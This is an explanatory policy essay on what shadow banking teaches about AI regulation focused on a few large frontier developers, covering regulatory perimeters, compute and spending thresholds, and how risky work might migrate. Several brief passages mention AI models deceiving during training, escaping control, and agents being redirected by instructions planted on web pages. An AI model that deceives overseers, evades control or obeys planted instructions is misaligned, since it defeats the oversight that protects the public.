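# Shadow banking as a warning for AI oversight that centres on a few large developers

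## What shadow banking is and why it is compared with AI oversight

Shadow banking is borrowing and lending that works like banking but takes place outside the government supervision that banks face. It had grown enormous by 2007, and its collapse helped turn trouble in the American mortgage market into a worldwide financial crisis. Lawyers and AI researchers have since looked to that crisis for lessons about AI. The European Union and several American states now put safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI models, much as financial supervisors once concentrated on banks. The worry is that risky AI work will then grow where regulators aren't looking.

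### What banks get and what they owe

Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank at any time, but the bank lends that money out as mortgages and business loans that are repaid over years. Economists call this maturity transformation. It is useful because savers keep ready access to their cash and borrowers get long loans, but it is also fragile.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and $10 million of its owners' money. It keeps $10 million in cash and lends out the other $100 million. If it can hold the loans until they are repaid, it can pay every depositor in full. But if it had to sell the loans this week, buyers might offer only $70 million, leaving it with $80 million to cover $100 million of deposits. The first depositors to withdraw would get all their money and the last would get nothing. A depositor who suspects that others will withdraw therefore has good reason to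 go first, even if she thinks the loans are sound, and a run happens when many depositors act this way. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, treat a run as a shift between two equilibria, in which the same bank with the same loans can survive or fail depending on what people believe. They acknowledge that economists poorly understand what triggers the shift.

A bank's failure also spreads losses to its creditors. Jackson and Pernoud give the example of a bank that owes 1 unit to a neighbour. When the bank's outside investments fall from 1.5 units to 0.5, it can pay only half of the debt, and the neighbour's worth drops from 1.5 units to 1 even though the neighbour's own investments have not changed. Bankruptcy costs of 0.5 units would reduce the neighbour's worth further, to 0.5.

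Governments responded to this fragility with a bargain. Banks get deposit insurance, which removes most depositors' reason to run, and they can borrow from the central bank when they are short of cash. In return, they accept capital requirements, which set the share of a bank's assets that owners' money must fund. In the example above, that share is 10 out of 110, or about 9%, and the owners lose that money before depositors lose any. Banks also accept prudential supervision, in which officials continually check whether a firm can absorb losses and meet withdrawals. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article that proposes the same method for AI companies, describes supervision in general as giving government staff wide discretion and powers to gather information.

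A bank with a public guarantee needs rules to restrain it, because it has a motive to gamble when taxpayers would bear part of the loss. This combination of guarantees and rules mostly worked. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Bernanke (2012) credits deposit insurance, central-bank lending and supervision with making traditional runs by depositors largely obsolete.

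### Banking without the bargain

Paul McCulley, a managing director at the bond investor PIMCO, coined the term "shadow banking system" at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole in August 2007. He explained it in print on 5 September that year, in PIMCO's *Teton Reflections*. He wrote that real banks fund themselves with insured deposits and can borrow from the Federal Reserve, while shadow banks fund themselves with commercial paper, which is uninsured short-term corporate debt. When the paper matures, investors can decline to lend again, and the borrower must then find cash elsewhere or sell assets at fire-sale prices. When McCulley wrote this, the market for commercial paper backed by pools of assets had just shrunk by nearly $200 billion in a few weeks.

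The usual definition has changed little since. Bernanke describes a diverse set of institutions and markets that together carry out the traditional functions of banking, but outside the system of regulated deposit-takers or only loosely linked to it. His examples include money-market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw on demand, as with a bank deposit but without the insurance. They also include conduits, which are separate legal entities, usually sponsored by a bank, that fund long-term assets with short-term debt. Official bodies now prefer the term "nonbank financial intermediation".

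These firms had no public guarantee, so they had to reassure their lenders in other ways. Bernanke lists collateral, limits on what money-market funds could hold, and the approval of credit-rating agencies. Investors and regulators wrongly believed that such safeguards would prevent runs. McCulley's later essay for PIMCO, *The Shadow Banking System and Hyman Minsky’s Economic Journey*, attributes the error to habit, since shadow-bank debt had until then always been as good as a bank deposit and people assumed it still was.

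"Shadow" means outside bank supervision, and the term can apply to large, well-known firms. Lehman Brothers was one of Wall Street's best-known investment banks, and American International Group (AIG) was a giant insurer. Both had some supervision of other kinds. Bernanke recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the parent companies of the largest investment banks, but only under a voluntary scheme with no statutory force. Insurance regulators watched AIG's insurance business, and a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had authority over the group. Yet hardly anyone supervised AIG Financial Products, the unit whose derivatives trades caused major losses. Lightly regulated firms also had to report little, so officials lacked data that might have shown them the danger.

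For AI, the AIG case suggests looking at lightly watched departments of well-known companies, as well as the unknown laboratories with rented data centres that the word "shadow" may bring to mind.

Fein (2013), in *The Shadow Banking Charade*, disputes the usual account of where shadow banking came from. She argues that it emerged inside the regulated banking system in the 1980s and 1990s, and that regulators encouraged it because the traditional banking model had become outmoded. She says they began to describe it as sinister and external only after the crisis. Bernanke's wording ("or only loosely linked") is compatible with part of this, as is McCulley's remark that shadow banks usually relied on conventional banks with access to the central bank. If Fein is right, it is too simple to say that risk escaped regulation because regulators weren't watching, since they had encouraged shadow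 banking to grow.

### Whom AI oversight covers

A frontier developer is a firm that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counts five to ten such firms in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Lawmakers often single out such firms or their models with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a certain amount of training computation. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the approach is appealing because training computation is measurable and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. But training computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself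 a proxy for risk.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that any model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its most extensive duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws for the largest frontier developers, and add that an Illinois law will soon bring in outside auditors.

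The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a different kind of instrument. In *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), NDTV Profit names the accord's six corporate signatories and reports that it has no legal force. The Associated Press describes its contents in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

| Measure | Trigger | Covered firms | Main duty |
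|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or a Commission decision | Any provider of such a general-purpose model | Evaluate and attack-test the model; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | The largest frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state |
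| New York RAISE Act | Scale of frontier development | The largest frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier development | Frontier developers | Hire independent auditors |
| White House accord | Signature | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all voluntary |

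Only the accord names specific companies. The state laws are entity-based regulation, so a developer's duties depend on what kind of firm it is, and above all on its size. The European duties depend on the model, regardless of who made it. In practice these tests cover much the same few companies, which is why people speak of oversight of "a few large developers". But a company can grow past a threshold or deliberately stay below it, which it cannot do with a list of names.

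The federal government has no statute comparable to the state laws. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a review of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes the review as voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

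By 2 December, when Ramzanali and Lenhart assessed the situation, more durable schemes were still proposals. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested an industry self-regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers a draft bill that would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked, the company promised to rewrite parts of it. If Congress passed a similar bill, several rows of the table would change.

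### Three kinds of migration

Any set of rules has a perimeter, the line between the firms or activities it covers and those it does not. Migration is the movement of an activity from inside the perimeter to outside it. This can happen in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Work can move to other firms, as when a bank turns down a borrower because the loan would tie up too much capital and a nonbank lender makes the loan instead. In AI, the equivalent would be a smaller developer taking on a project that a covered company has dropped or slowed down, or a company keeping its training runs just below the legal threshold. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues against fixed thresholds altogether because of the second possibility.

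Activity can also move to other countries. The Hoover Institution thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their jurisdictions, but it treats the development of frontier models as a global activity that is much harder to govern. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* describes the extreme case as a race to the bottom, in which the harm occurs in one country and the profits go to another.

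The least obvious route is a change of form, in which the work stays with the same company, perhaps with the same staff, and only its legal or technical shape changes. Banks did this when they placed assets in conduits. This is called regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to face lighter rules while its economic substance stays the same. An AI developer might keep a powerful model for its own research instead of selling access to it, which is known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European rules for frontier AI as they stood in 2025 and identifies three gaps that could let internally deployed systems escape oversight. One of them is ambiguity about whether the rules apply.

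A developer might also build on an existing model instead of training a new one. California's legislators foresaw this in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *Legal Considerations* explains that the bill's final version also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to further train a covered model.

Growth outside the regulatory perimeter counts as migration only if the rules caused it. Bernanke gives two reasons for the rise of shadow banking. One is regulatory arbitrage. The other is that large investors wanted cash-like places to keep their money, and banks could not fully meet that demand, partly because the law barred them from paying interest on business checking accounts and capped deposit insurance. This second reason also involves regulation, but not an attempt to avoid supervision. The same distinction matters for AI, where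 small developers may catch up simply because computation gets cheaper.

Rules can reduce total risk even if some risky work migrates. If a tenth of it leaves and the remaining nine tenths become much safer, the public is probably better off, unless the part that left was the most dangerous or became far more dangerous. The question is therefore how much risky work strict duties on a few large developers would push out of sight, by each of the three routes, and whether total risk would end up higher than without those duties.

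### Who has made the comparison

Hardly anyone has examined shadow banking as a warning for AI oversight that centres on a few large developers. Comparisons between AI oversight and financial regulation are common, but most have another purpose.

Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, invokes shadow banking by name. In a post about a working paper he co-wrote for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Paech and Cohen, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*), he recalls a shadow-banking sector of some $60 trillion that operated almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He concludes that governments must impose reporting duties in advance so that they can see such activity, and that rules should follow economic substance instead of legal form. But the opaque actors who worry Paech are largely the big technology companies themselves. He likens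 them to the shadow banks, which is a reason for more oversight of the largest firms. In the argument about migration, those firms are the equivalent of ordinary banks and the shadow banks are other actors, so the concern is what oversight of the largest firms might displace.

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, comes closer to the migration argument without using the term "shadow banking". He calls the problem facing AI governance "structurally analogous" to the one that faced banking regulation before 2008. He proposes making the largest laboratories "Systemically Important AI Institutions" with heavier duties, an idea borrowed from the stricter regime that regulators later built for the most important banks. The possible failures he lists for his own scheme include stringent rules that push work underground, which he calls "shadow AI", and uneven adoption that creates regulatory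 havens. He offers remedies for both, such as a perimeter that moves with the frontier and a common international baseline, but does not test whether they would work. He also leaves developers who refuse to comply outside the scope of the paper.

Other publications compare AI with different aspects of finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) applies the idea of systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down a whole system, but cautions that financial markets work within better-defined limits than AI does. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* also mentions shadow banking, but focuses on the AI investment boom, which it likens to the housing bubble. We would learn little from a crash in AI shares about where dangerous models are built.

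A bank that gives up its licence loses deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which discourages it from leaving the regulated sector. None of the AI duties in the table comes with a similar benefit to discourage migration. When shadow banks failed, the Federal Reserve could still provide emergency lending to their markets. Mehta points out that no such backstop exists for an AI system that has escaped control.

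## The case that overseeing a few named firms moves risk elsewhere

A great deal of lending grew up outside the regulatory perimeter despite the benefits of a banking licence. The British economist Charles Goodhart offered a general explanation in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that a rule that "actually bites" puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside the perimeter, so customers and money move to the firms outside. By the same reasoning, the stricter the duties on a handful of AI developers, the more work will go to developers the duties don't cover.

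### The boundary problem

Goodhart argues that a rule that changes what a bank does must stop it from doing something it would have preferred, usually something profitable. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* applies this to an old proposal to limit deposit insurance to "narrow banks" that hold only safe assets they can sell quickly. Such banks would rarely fail, but they would earn little and so pay depositors little. Other banks would pay more, grow faster and before long supply most of the economy's credit, leaving the government to protect the part of the system that mattered least.

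When trouble comes, creditors of the unprotected firms tend to move their money back to protected ones, which forces the unprotected firms to sell assets at fire-sale prices and deepens the crisis. Britain went through something similar in the 1970s. Constraints on ordinary banks, only some of them regulatory, had left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the official controls. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and a 1979 law extended supervision to all banks.

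Governments could forbid banks from owning or lending to unregulated firms, but according to the appendix, such a ban probably wouldn't hold for long. Foreign banks could step in, or hedge funds could jointly set up an institution to serve as their bank. If business outside the perimeter stays visibly more profitable for years, it will find funding somewhere. *Border Problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds that the border between countries is also porous.

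Goodhart accepts that his own proposals have the same weakness, including one for capital requirements that tighten during booms. The appendix suggests that if regulated firms aren't looking for ways round a rule, the rule may be having no effect. This makes the argument hard to test on AI. Most of the American state duties in force require disclosure, and if few developers have rearranged their work to escape them, the reason may only be that the duties require little.

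### How a small cost can move a loan

In an invented example, a bank lends $100 million. Its shareholders expect a return of 10% a year, while its depositors and other lenders accept 4%. If the capital requirement is 8%, shareholders fund $8 million of the loan, which costs the bank $800,000 a year. Depositors and other lenders fund the remaining $92 million, which costs $3.68 million a year. Raising the requirement by one percentage point replaces $1 million of funding at 4% with $1 million at 10%, which adds $60,000 a year to the bank's costs.

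A nonbank lender with no capital requirement wants to make the same loan. Its funding costs 0.2 percentage points more than the bank's did at the start, a difference of $200,000 a year.

| Capital requirement | Bank's yearly funding cost | Increase | Nonbank's yearly funding cost | Cheaper lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4.48 million | none | $4.68 million | Bank |
| 10% | $4.60 million | $120,000 | $4.68 million | Bank |
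| 13% | $4.78 million | $300,000 | $4.68 million | Nonbank |

The loan moves from the bank to a lender outside supervisors' view once the requirement rises above about 11.3%. Below that level, the rule costs the bank or its borrower some money, but the loan stays at the bank. Borrowers in a real market have different alternatives, so lending would move out gradually as the requirement rose.

The example probably overstates the bank's extra cost. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders and lenders should accept lower returns, though economists disagree about how much of the extra cost this offsets. Brookings' *Higher bank capital requirements would come at a price* gives tax as one reason equity still costs more than debt, because American companies can deduct interest payments but not dividends. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of "Substantially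 Heightened" Capital Requirements*, expected only modest effects from higher requirements. They still worried about migration, and the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, quotes them on this in *Fixing What Ain't Broken* to argue against tougher rules. Even a modest cost can matter in lending because borrowers have little reason to care whose money they receive.

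### The argument as critics of AI thresholds make it

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill's thresholds were a cost of $100 million and 10²⁶ operations of training, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous".

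Newsom's objection is that danger may arise outside the perimeter whatever the law does, whereas Goodhart argues that the perimeter itself pushes business out. Newsom didn't treat his objection as a reason to reject every such law, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out large developers.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objects to fixed compute thresholds in particular. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and describes several ways to get more capability without crossing one. A developer can let a finished model do more computation each time it answers, train a small model on a large one's output (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Developers also do all of these for ordinary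 commercial reasons.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further, calling any threshold "made to be gamed" in its summary of *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between its investing partner Guido Appenzeller and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault. A company might, for instance, outsource its training to keep the cost off its own books. Appenzeller also asks whose computation should count when a startup builds on somebody else's open model. The startup may not know how much computation went into the original, and the original's developer may not know either if it started from another model. SB 1047's trigger for further training applied only if the original was itself a covered model, which the startup might be unable to find out.

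Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb", because chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. By his figures, a single Nvidia H100 chip, at four quadrillion operations a second, would need about 800 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a chip a thousand times faster would need about ten months. He is right that a number written into law today could catch hobbyists in a decade or so, but this is a reason to update the number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends this flexibility.

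A company that knows whether a threshold will apply to it can also plan to stay just below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw a sharp line. According to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, size limits in finance have caused activity to cluster just below the ceiling.

a16z has a direct commercial interest in this debate. Appenzeller says that he invests in small AI companies and attends their board meetings. The firm would prefer a revenue trigger, or better still, rules on harmful uses of AI in place of rules on its development. Either would spare most young companies that are still building their first product. A revenue trigger also has an obvious hole, since internal deployment brings in no sales. By Appenzeller's account, some of a16z's startups spent $100 million on training within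 their first twelve months.

Anyone can check his points about accounting, whatever his motives. His view of the danger is a bigger problem for the migration argument than his motives are. He says that today's models can't really innovate and that any harmful information they provide is usually a Google search away. If he is right, very little risk would move with the work. His main complaint is that thresholds hurt startups and help China. Someone who fears hidden AI risk can accept his account of how easily firms could avoid thresholds without accepting that complaint or his view of the danger.

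### What has to be true for AI work to move

The loan in the example moved because the rule raised the bank's costs, another lender could make the same loan, and the borrower was free to switch. For AI work to move in the same way, similar conditions would have to hold, and the evidence that they do is uneven.

The direct cost of compliance looks like a weak motive for the largest developers to avoid oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that it will be a small fraction of the cost of development. That is plausible, since a compliance staff costing $10 million would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Unlike a bank, which needs more capital for every loan it makes and so has a new reason to avoid the requirement each time, a developer can reuse most of its safety framework for the next model.

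The same paperwork is a far greater burden for a small company. Appenzeller describes startups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training, for whom an impact report would be a serious interruption. This gives growing companies a reason to stay below a threshold. But he says their boards discuss responses such as keeping out of a regulated market and accepting slower development. In those cases some of the work doesn't happen at all, rather than moving elsewhere.

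Delay could give developers a stronger motive than paperwork to move work beyond the reach of oversight. A developer that has to hold back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one loses customers during the months when its lead is worth most. Disclosure laws cause little delay, but a licence or a mandatory review before release could cause a lot, and the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that officials can already hold a model back. The migration argument is therefore more persuasive against proposals for stricter control than against existing disclosure laws.

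Whether a workable substitute exists depends on what the customer wants. A dollar from a nonbank is the same as a dollar from a bank, but a small laboratory's model may be much worse than the best one available. A company that needs the best model will stay with a frontier developer and accept the effects of regulation. Someone who wants a single capability may need much less, as in Appenzeller's example of a fairly small model fine-tuned to know about rockets. For a harmful use, the model only has to be good enough for the task, and one two years behind the frontier might be. The case for migration is strongest here, but it also implies that some dangerous work could happen outside the large developers even if they faced no rules.

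Money moves easily to startups. Appenzeller says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, which suggests that researchers who find a large company's procedures tiresome can leave and get funding. He knows of one company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. None of this shows that oversight causes investors or researchers to move, since they have plenty of other reasons to prefer startups.

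Customers can move away from overseen firms more easily in some markets than in others. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and Appenzeller says that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used. But a hospital or bank may want a supplier that outsiders have audited. According to a footnote in the appendix on the boundary problem, regulation sometimes raises profits by giving customers more confidence in the product.

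Moving abroad helps a developer only if it can do without the customers it leaves behind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that strict British rules could cause "regulatory flight" because the British market is fairly small. It suggests that European Union rules are more likely to spread elsewhere, since few large companies want to give up European sales. A laboratory that sells nothing, or gives its models away, has less to lose by leaving.

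In a crisis, investors fled shadow banks for safer places, partly because governments backed those places. AI has little to match this rush back to safety. No AI developer offers a comparable guarantee, so an accident at an obscure laboratory wouldn't necessarily send its users to the large companies, and it could do damage without a run.

### How much moves, and how dangerous it becomes

In *Supervisors seek to manage shadow banking risks*, Wood compares risk in the financial system to a lump of dough, which changes shape when squeezed but doesn't shrink. If that were true, strict rules on a few firms would be pointless.

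Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, give reason to doubt that moving risk elsewhere increases harm overall. They use estimates from the American mortgage market, where shadow banks account for more than half of activity. Tightening the rule on banks' borrowing by one percentage point reduces banks' investment in mortgages by 5% and raises shadow banks' investment by 4%. If, for simplicity, each group starts with $100 billion of mortgages, banks invest $5 billion less and shadow banks $4 billion more. The overall harm from lending would then rise only if a dollar lent by a shadow bank did over 25% more harm than a dollar lent by a bank. This calculation leaves out the benefit of making the banks themselves safer.

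The economists conclude that somewhat stricter rules would be worthwhile despite the leakage, unless banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks' lending harms others more than banks' lending does. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022) reviews other models of the same problem and finds that tighter capital rules can enlarge shadow banking and still leave society better off.

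Migration affects how strict a rule should be. In Dávila and Walther's calibrated model, banks and shadow banks are substitutes, so a government that can't regulate shadow banks should regulate banks more lightly than if it could regulate both. In their theory, the opposite holds when the unregulated activity is a complement, meaning it grows and shrinks with the regulated one. Some AI work outside the perimeter may well be a complement. A small developer that distils a large company's model, or fine-tunes one the company has released, depends on that company's work. If strict duties led the company to guard its models more closely, the small developer would have less to build on. A foreign laboratory that trains its own models from scratch is a substitute, so the worry about migration still applies to it.

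Regulators can even welcome migration. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* reports that British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London. Their job was to keep important British banks from overstretching themselves, not to stop other lenders from making bad loans. AI regulators could seldom take that attitude, because a bad property loan mostly hurts the lender and those exposed to it, whereas a model that helps someone build a weapon could hurt people anywhere, whoever trained it. A modest amount of migration could therefore do more harm in AI than in mortgage lending, particularly if the developers who pick up the work are less careful.

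The appendix also accepts that some firms will shrink to escape a rule, because a small fund can fail without bringing down anyone else. It would let a large hedge fund choose between closer supervision and a smaller presence in the market, and it predicts that most would choose to shrink. Similarly, a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold has done what regulators wanted, so long as the smaller model is less dangerous. Distillation and the other techniques that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes make that less certain each year.

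Goodhart doesn't conclude that this makes regulation futile. The appendix recommends drawing the boundary where customers are least likely to see the firms outside it as substitutes for those inside, and redrawing it as markets change. For AI, that favours a boundary around the few developers whose models nobody else can match, for as long as that remains true.

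## The case for keeping oversight on the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose roughly that kind of boundary. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on what they spend on AI research, regardless of which models they build or what their customers do with them. Rules on particular models and uses would remain, but in a supporting role.

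### Why they would regulate the firm

Part of the case for keeping oversight on the largest developers is that compute thresholds already miss capable models. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, which improved its results without the huge increase in training computation that many people had expected. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

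Even counting the operations is difficult. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 99% of the computation. By mid-2025, observers thought later stages took 10 to 20%, and some of those stages relied on data that other models had generated. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate that data, and whether to count a run twice if it fails and restarts halfway. They would also have to decide how to treat a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a powerful successor below the threshold. If states decided these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

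Lawmakers could impose duties once a model shows a dangerous tendency, such as persistent deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution for now because researchers disagree about how to measure such tendencies. They also point out that a developer that could avoid regulation by not finding a danger would have a good reason not to look for one, and the public currently relies on these companies to look.

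Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. A test of either model alone might find little wrong, but a regulator with authority over the whole company could ask how it keeps the two apart.

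Under a firm-based law, nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to add serious risk. This largely stops activity from migrating out of oversight by changing form. A model the company keeps for its own research and a new system it assembles from old models both stay covered for as long as the company is.

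### The comparison with banks and insurers

American law already regulates some industries largely by firm. Many of a bank's or insurer's duties depend on the company's type and size, whereas drug law applies mainly to each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the products. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

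Supporters of keeping oversight on the largest developers think AI resembles banking. Attackers keep finding ways round a model's safeguards and plant instructions on web pages that an AI agent will read. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring a system after release, particularly if hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on it.

The comparison is reasonable, but the AIG case showed that a supervisor with authority over a whole company can still overlook a dangerous unit. Supervisors of an AI company could make the same mistake by concentrating on its public products and neglecting its internal research.

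### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Research is covered if it aims to produce models that learn from large and varied data and can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that builds only software for processing insurance claims would be exempt however much it spent. The $1 billion figure is an example, and lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

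Unlike the revenue test in SB 53, a spending test covers a laboratory that sells nothing. It would also exempt most startups. Appenzeller described some that spent $100 million on training in their first year, which is only a tenth of the threshold, though their other research costs would also count. The clause on planned spending could cover a newly funded laboratory before its first large training run, but officials would need to see its budget.

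Legislators would also have to revise the trigger for oversight less often if it were based on a developer's spending rather than on technical details of its models, because the companies that build the most capable models and the sums they spend change more slowly than the models do. A legislator with no technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators' time and technical competence to be scarce even if money isn't. A small staff could get to know the five to ten American firms at the frontier. If the same staff had to deal with every company that fine-tunes a model, it would learn little about any of them.

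The trigger determines only whom the law covers, not how strict it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options of increasing strictness: disclosure, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and inspection as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. They say some meaningful disclosure seems prudent but don't endorse anything beyond that. The pressure to migrate would come mainly from the stricter options, which could delay a product.

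### Splitting a company to stay under the line

A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could split its research between two subsidiaries with $750 million each, and neither would meet the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with such tricks before. Courts can sometimes pierce the corporate veil, ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat several businesses as one employer if they operate as an integrated enterprise.

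Banking law has tests for common control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or controls the election of most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control if the company exercises a controlling influence over the bank in some other way. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tests to work even better for AI, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious.

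That argument is convincing for subsidiaries, although a statute would have to add a rule that counts their spending together. Control tests are less useful when companies are connected by contract. Before 2008, a bank could sponsor a conduit and promise to support it without owning it in the usual sense. Similarly, an AI developer could pay an independent laboratory for research, or buy the results afterwards.

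The tests do not catch real competitors. If researchers leave a large developer and raise money for their own company, they have disguised nothing, and the new company can stay outside the perimeter until its spending reaches the trigger. Goodhart's argument was mostly about business moving to competitors like this.

### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it more worrying that a spending trigger could miss dangerous models altogether. Once someone has shown that a capability is possible, developers usually find cheaper ways to reproduce it. If a laboratory needs to spend $1 billion a year to reach some dangerous capability today, and the cost halves every year, it would need only $125 million a year after three years, far below the trigger. Lawmakers could keep lowering the trigger, but the rules would then cover more and more companies and lose the advantages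 of regulating only a few.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that oversight of the largest firms might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think it would still be necessary, because the newest systems would bring dangers of their own, such as more sophisticated deception during training. On how to regulate everything behind the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer".

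They think a second set of firm-based rules could work as long as the dangerous models came from a manageable number of companies, but they doubt that this would last. In their view, strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive cooperation between governments. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

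This is a large concession, because it makes the case for a small perimeter depend on how far the largest developers are ahead of everyone else. Their lead can shrink without any change in the law. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that a few weeks after the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. An American spending test would not apply to most people who download such a model, since hardly any of them spend $1 billion a year on research.

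But the concession isn't a reason to stop overseeing the large developers. Capabilities would get cheaper whether or not the leading companies had any duties. Removing the duties would not make small developers more careful, and it would leave officials knowing less about the large ones.

Oversight of the leaders could also give governments some warning of new risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. If a frontier model can suddenly find serious flaws in hospital software, cheaper models may do the same a year or two later, and hospitals could use that time to repair their systems. The warning helps only if the delay is long enough for people to act. Overseeing only the leaders would also miss the smaller, specialised models that worried Newsom, since the leaders may never build anything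 similar.

### When only the downstream firm has duties

Regulating the companies that turn models into products, instead of the models' developers, could make those products less safe. Lawmakers may prefer this approach if they doubt they can keep up with developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses game theory to show how the harm could arise, but doesn't measure the effect of any real law.

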